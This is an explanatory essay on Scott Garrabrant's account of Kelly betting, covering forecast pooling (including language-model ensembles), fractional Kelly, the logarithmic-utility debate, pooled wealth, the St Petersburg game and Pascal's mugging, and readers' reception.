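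Recent forecasting studies don't settle whether linear or geometric pooling is better in practice. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, measured how often a pair of language models matched or beat the best model in their comparison group, judged by Brier score. Of 1,121 pairs, 6.2% did so with a simple average and 4.6% with equal-weight geometric pooling. When weights were fitted on a random half of the data and tested on the other half, the figures were 28.1% for the linear rule and 7.5% for the geometric one. However, the fitted weights didn't have to sum to one, so the linear rule could also shift every forecast up or down, which no wealth-weighted average can do.

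Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, also found that fitted weights help. On 94 questions whose answers became known after the models were trained, two methods that learned how to combine 15 models beat every single model and every standard average he tried. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) averaged five runs of a forecasting system on the log-odds scale, which is the same as geometric pooling for yes-or-no questions. This worked better in practice than averaging the probabilities, though the paper's formal argument supports the ordinary average. The choice of weights seems to matter at least as much as the choice of pooling method, which is mildly encouraging for a scheme that gets its weights from past results.

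### Where the bets stop adding up

Compositionality holds only if the bookmaker takes no margin. If a winning bet earns only 95 cents on the dollar, Garrabrant stakes $17.89 on heads and Kelly stakes $79.47 on tails, for a net $61.58 on tails, but Marge bets only $56.32. The weights also update slightly wrongly, because a head leaves Garrabrant with 5.7 times as much money as Kelly instead of 6 times.

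They can fix this by betting with each other first. Suppose Garrabrant accepts $23.16 of Kelly's bet on the bookmaker's terms and places no bet of his own. She bets the other $56.32 with the bookmaker, which is exactly Marge's bet. After a head, he has $123.16 and she has $20.53, so the ratio is back to 6 to 1. Kelly does no worse than before, and Garrabrant gets a bet he considers better. But the group needs a way to make and enforce such deals, which may be harder for two strangers than for two hypotheses in one person's head.

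A different failure appears when groups bargain with other groups. The December 2025 LessWrong post that has one possible self pay the other not to bet also looks at two societies, each of which already makes decisions by Nash bargaining among its members. Let B and C be the products of the members' gains in the two societies, and let b and c be what those products would be if the societies didn't cooperate. Bargaining between the societies maximises

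(B − b)(C − c),

while bargaining among all the members at once, with each member's disagreement point unchanged, maximises B × C. The two generally recommend different things unless b and c are zero. Garrabrant's bettors avoid the problem because their disagreement point is having no money. Groups of people who can manage on their own don't have such a convenient zero, so it matters who bargains as a unit.

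Garrabrant argues that where boundaries are drawn matters under majority rule, because letting the wrong person into a voting bloc may make the bloc switch sides, and all its members' votes switch too. Proportional rules remove that worry. He thinks much of what people call politics is really a fight over boundaries. When a commenter asked what he had in mind, he mentioned coalition-building, conflicts over transparency, and disputes about the rights of individuals and of the groups they belong to, such as families, corporations and states. He was reluctant to discuss particular political questions.

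The point about boundaries applies to beliefs too. Suppose heads has a probability of 60% and tails 40%. Someone who put all their confidence in the single likeliest world would choose heads. But if they counted heads with rain and heads without rain as separate worlds, at 30% each, they would switch to tails. Splitting belief in proportion to probability avoids this, since the two heads worlds still add up to 60%.

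Another commenter asked whether this means that some voting systems are impossible to gerrymander, and whether such systems must have other faults. One possibility is to draw a single ballot at random in each district. If the districts have equal numbers of voters, each party's expected number of seats is proportional to its votes, wherever the boundaries lie. But a candidate with very little support will sometimes win. Money is easier to divide because Garrabrant and Kelly can each bet their own part of it, while a district with one seat must give the whole seat to one person. The December 2025 post also partly defends boundaries, since a neighbourhood may want someone to represent its particular needs, but it expresses doubt that real gerrymandering achieves this.

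## Deciding when to bet less, and when not to use the rule

Some gamblers find full Kelly bets too large and stake a fixed fraction of them, such as half. Garrabrant admits that this practice, called fractional Kelly betting, can look like a hack, but he justifies it as a way to average your own probability with the one implied by the market's odds. Suppose a gambler thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, while the market's odds imply 50%. He doesn't fully trust his own estimate, so he averages the two and bets as if the chance were 55%. With $100 at even odds, he stakes $10, half the $20 he would stake on his own estimate.

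Because Kelly bets add up, he can also think of himself as two agents with $50 each. One holds his own view and bets 20% of its money on heads. The other agrees with the market and doesn't bet.

If the coin lands heads, the first agent has $60 and the second still has $50. If no money moves between them, the first agent now bets 20% of $60, or $12. A Bayesian who began by trusting the two views equally would bet the same amount, because a head shifts the odds to 6 to 5 in favour of the 60% view. But a half-Kelly bettor stakes 10% of the combined $110, or $11, which is what the first agent would bet if it had only $55. In effect, $5 has moved from the agent with Garrabrant's own view to the agent with the market's. Garrabrant calls this subsidising his deference to the market.

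After a tail, the market's agent subsidizes the first agent instead, topping it up from $40 to $45. The half-Kelly bettor then stakes $9, where the Bayesian would stake $8. So half Kelly isn't always more cautious than the Bayesian, because it keeps the two views at equal weight whatever happens.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* had already explained fractional Kelly as an average with the market's belief. If the market's probability is m and the bettor's is p, a full Kelly bettor stakes (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth. Staking a fraction λ of that gives

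λ(p − m)/(1 − m) = (p′ − m)/(1 − m), where p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m.

The paper also suggests how to choose λ. Someone who has seen t flips of a coin, and thinks the market's odds are based on t′ other flips, can set λ = t/(t + t′). Half Kelly then suits someone who thinks the market's odds reflect as much information as they have.

If everyone bets this way, the market price weights each trader's belief by wealth times λ. In the paper's simulation, 100 traders each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount on an event with a true probability of 50%. Over 150 rounds, the price kept swinging after the observed frequency had settled. The price closely followed a weighted frequency in which each result counted 4% less than the next one, so a result lost half its influence in about 17 rounds. Discounting older results might help if the true probability were changing, but here it was constant, so the market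 discounted good evidence.

### Whether winners should raise their stakes

A commenter asked why people who are beating the market shouldn't conclude that they are better than the market. Garrabrant answers in the post that he doesn't fully trust his reasoning, or his ability to update his own view correctly, so he defers more than he would under Bayes' rule.

The commenter has a good case in the long run. If the coin is fair, the half-Kelly bettor typically loses half their money in about 138 flips and keeps losing. The Bayesian can never lose more than the $50 that belongs to the first agent. If the 60% view is right, the Bayesian gradually moves to full Kelly, while the half-Kelly bettor's money keeps growing at about three-quarters of the full Kelly rate. But the Bayesian typically takes about 120 flips to get ahead. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* supports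 the commenter's view and recommends raising λ after being right and lowering it after being wrong. A fixed fraction seems more sensible for someone who makes few bets, or who changes their methods so often that their record is a poor guide to their next bet.

Most people should probably start by deferring a good deal to others. The paper mentions an online contest, ProbabilitySports, in which a simple average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. Overconfidence also makes people bet too much. If Garrabrant says 60% on an even-odds bet and the truth is 55%, his full Kelly stake is twice what it should be, and his money typically stops growing. Half Kelly gives him the right stake.

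Half Kelly can appeal even to people who know the true probabilities. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets. The bettors started with $1,000, and each bet returned an average of $1.14 on the dollar.

| Result after 700 bets | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
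| Lowest wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that ended above $1,000 | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 16.6% | 0.1% |

The full Kelly bettor in the worst run lost 98% of their money despite having an advantage in every bet. These half-Kelly bettors know the odds, so they bet less because they want less risk, not because they are deferring to anyone. This suggests that Kelly betting may itself be a matter of taste.

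### Whether this is only logarithmic utility

People who value money logarithmically make Kelly bets simply by maximising expected utility. Two LessWrong posts from 2021 debated whether there is more to the rule than that.

SimonM, in *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, emphasises repeated bets that compound. For example, a stock that is equally likely to rise 50% or fall 40% gains 5% on average, but one rise and one fall turn $100 into $90. An investor who keeps only 10% of their wealth in the stock ends the same two rounds with $100.80. SimonM accepts that maximising logarithmic utility gives the same advice. He says he doesn't really know what his utility function is, but he does know that he wants a policy he can repeat without risking ruin.

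*Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility* replies that repetition makes no difference to someone who values every dollar equally. When bets are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values, so this person should go all-in every time. Anyone who finds that crazy over 100 rounds doesn't value every dollar equally, and shouldn't go all-in on a single bet either. The economist Jan Mossin proved that, for a whole family of utility functions, a long series of bets doesn't push cautious people towards Kelly betting. Kelly betting still has one advantage, which is that no other strategy can finish ahead of it more than half the time. This matters to people who want to be richer than their neighbours. Kelly is also a decent rule of thumb, according to the reply, because people seem to value money roughly logarithmically.

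The economist Paul Samuelson had pressed a similar objection for decades. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011, reprinted from an older paper), he accepts that a Kelly bettor who plays for long enough will almost certainly end up richer than someone using a different strategy, but denies that this makes Kelly best for any finite number of bets. Someone who values money by its square root should stake about 38% of their wealth on the 60% coin, whether they face one flip or a million. After a typical 100 flips they would have about $111, against a Kelly bettor's $750, but they would accept that for a better chance of a huge fortune. Someone whose utility is −1 divided by their wealth should stake about 10%, almost exactly half the Kelly stake.

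Ziemba, a longtime advocate of Kelly investing, concedes that Samuelson is right about the theory. Another of Samuelson's papers, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, makes the point almost entirely in one-syllable words.

Garrabrant's argument avoids this objection because it never appeals to the long run. But it tells someone who values money linearly to make the same bets as someone with logarithmic utility, so you can't tell from a person's bets which reason they had. *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* argues that the reasons are still different, because how good an outcome is and how to average over uncertain outcomes are separate questions. A commenter there was unconvinced. He said that if he had to write down values for a robot acting for him, he would first ask how it averaged them, then adjust his numbers to get the behaviour he wanted.

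For bets with money, the commenter seems right. What the fairness argument adds is a reason to make Kelly bets for a person who insists that their hundredth dollar matters as much as their first. (For a person who already values money logarithmically, it recommends betting even less.)

The two approaches can recommend different choices when a group's members want different things. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Under their independence axiom, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

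Garrabrant rejects this axiom, using the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob. If they had to choose between Atlanta, which Alice prefers, and Boston, which Bob strongly prefers, they would move to Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California that he would like even more. Because he would already do so well if he got the job, they agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't.

The usual objection is that a clever trader could charge such a couple to change their plan and then charge them again to change it back. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) replies that the trader can't do this to people who stick to their original plan. In the comments, the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that these people must either act against their preferences when the time comes or change those preferences, and that changing them doesn't defend the original ones.

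Kelly bettors don't have to take a side in this dispute. A commenter replying under Garrabrant's post about the couple notes that Kelly betting can be seen as ordinary expected-utility maximisation with the logarithm of wealth as utility. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* makes the same point against that post's claim that people who maximise long-run growth violate the axiom.

### Whose wealth counts

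Someone who accepts Kelly's rule can still be right to bet everything she has. Suppose 10,000 people with $100 each agree to share all their gains and losses, which gives them a pool of $1,000,000. A bookmaker offers one of them, and nobody else, an even-odds bet on a coin with a 60% chance of winning, independent of the pool's other risks. If she weren't sharing, her Kelly stake would be $20. But the Kelly stake for the whole pool is $200,000, far more than she has, so she should bet her entire $100. The pool gains $20 on average and risks only 0.01% of its wealth.

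If all the members could bet on that same flip, they should go back to $20 each. If they each had a separate coin, they should stake nearly everything, as one person with many independent bets should. *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* notes that the members of a large group sharing independent gambles would all be worse off if each individually maximised a geometric expectation. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* also treats Kelly betting and expectation maximization as suited to different problems.

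A person therefore has to decide whose wealth counts before using the rule. Garrabrant says it doesn't matter where you draw the boundaries around a group of Kelly bettors, but that assumes they can all take the same bets. Here only one member can bet, and she stakes $20 if only her own wealth counts but $100 if the whole pool counts.

This gives a more sympathetic reading of Bankman-Fried's willingness to stake $50,000 on a 10% chance. That would be about the Kelly stake if his $100,000 was part of a charitable pool of $500,000. The trillions of dollars that his causes could use don't justify a larger bet, because the rule depends on how much money the causes already have, and a cause that needs trillions may have very little. The other donors' money must also be safe from the same risk, which it isn't if their fortunes all depend on one company.

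Future income raises the same question. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* (2026) describes an eccentric who will take any even-money bet on a game that you have a 75% chance of winning, and suggests that most people's first answer about how much to stake is far too low. The Kelly rule is to stake half your wealth. If you have $10,000 in the bank, that could mean $5,000. If you also count $500,000 that you are sure to save over your career, half your wealth is $255,000, so you would stake the whole $10,000. People with uncertain jobs shouldn't count on saving that much.

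The rule also needs adjusting when extra money stops being useful. In a 300-flip version of Haghani and Dewey's capped coin game, a player who follows Kelly first bets $5 of their $25 and ends with about $238 on average. The best strategy first bets about $2 and averages nearly $247. The player has plenty of time to reach the cap and gains nothing beyond it, so their main concern is to avoid going broke.

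### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

One commenter asked whether Kelly bettors should reject the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play.

A Kelly bettor with $100 should pay at most about $7.80 to play the St Petersburg game. Daniel Bernoulli proposed solving the paradox with logarithmic utility in the eighteenth century, and *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* shows that averaging growth over time is mathematically equivalent. A commenter on *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* points out that if the prizes grow fast enough, even their expected logarithm is infinite, so neither approach fully solves the puzzle.

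The commenter on Garrabrant's post also noticed that a Kelly bettor never stakes more than a fraction p of their money on a scenario with probability p, however large the prize. This is correct for a simple bet that pays off only in that scenario. With a one-in-a-million chance of winning, a Kelly bettor with $100 should stake less than a hundredth of a cent.

Garrabrant hoped the sequence would help effective altruists with "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an astronomical payoff determines someone's decisions. If the mugger demands $5 or nothing, the person can't respond by betting less. An expected-value maximiser would pay $5 for a one-in-a-million chance of anything over about $5 million. At the same odds, a Kelly bettor with $100 would want a prize with more than 22,000 digits. That prize is still finite, so a mugger who can promise any amount will eventually succeed, unless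 he asks for everything the person has.

The same commenter wondered whether a Kelly bettor might stake more on a bet with a lower average return, and this can happen. The commenter's two bets both return an average of $1.40 on the dollar, and the Kelly stake on the safer one is about 36% of the bettor's money. A bet with a 90% chance of returning $1.30 on the dollar has an average return of only $1.17, but its Kelly stake is about 57%.

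### Where zero is

Geometric averages make sense only for quantities that can't be negative, and they depend on where zero is. Suppose you can have 40 units of something for certain, or an equal chance of 10 or 100. The gamble has a geometric mean of about 32, so the rule favors the certain 40. If you add 100 units to every outcome, the gamble's geometric mean becomes about 148, and the rule now favors the gamble over the certain 140, even though the differences between the outcomes are the same.

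A commenter on *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* thinks geometric averages suit wealth but not welfare, because there seems to be no limit to how bad an outcome can be, and credits Eric Neyman with an objection along these lines. The piece itself notes that someone who maximised the geometric expectation of total welfare might need to know whether distant aliens exist before making a decision that affects only people on Earth.

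Maximizing the geometric expectation can give bad answers even when it is clear what counts as zero. In one of the post's examples, only 1,000 people are left alive. They can choose a 51% chance that everyone survives and a 49% chance that everyone dies, or the certain survival of 500 people picked at random. Each person has a 51% chance of surviving under the first option and a 50% chance under the second. The geometric expectation of survivors is zero for the first option and 500 for the second, so maximizing it means choosing the second. It would even mean choosing one certain survivor over a 99% chance that all 1,000 survive and a 1% chance that none do, which is very hard to defend. With money, a bettor can usually avoid this problem by staking a little less than everything.

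### How readers received the post

Many readers liked the explanation. One commenter said it was the first intuitive account of Kelly betting that worked for them after years of looking. In LessWrong's review of 2022 posts, one reviewer put "decent probability" on the sequence being the year's most important contribution and thought this was its best post. But the reviewer was far from confident, was unsure how to apply or check the ideas, and was sad that so little had been built on the sequence.

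Another reader agreed about the sequence's quality and suggested that people had engaged with it so little because the mathematics looks simple but the concepts are hard. When a reader praised the sequence's solid theoretical grounding, Garrabrant replied that he had mostly put related ideas together, and that he had originally meant to work out the theory before publishing.
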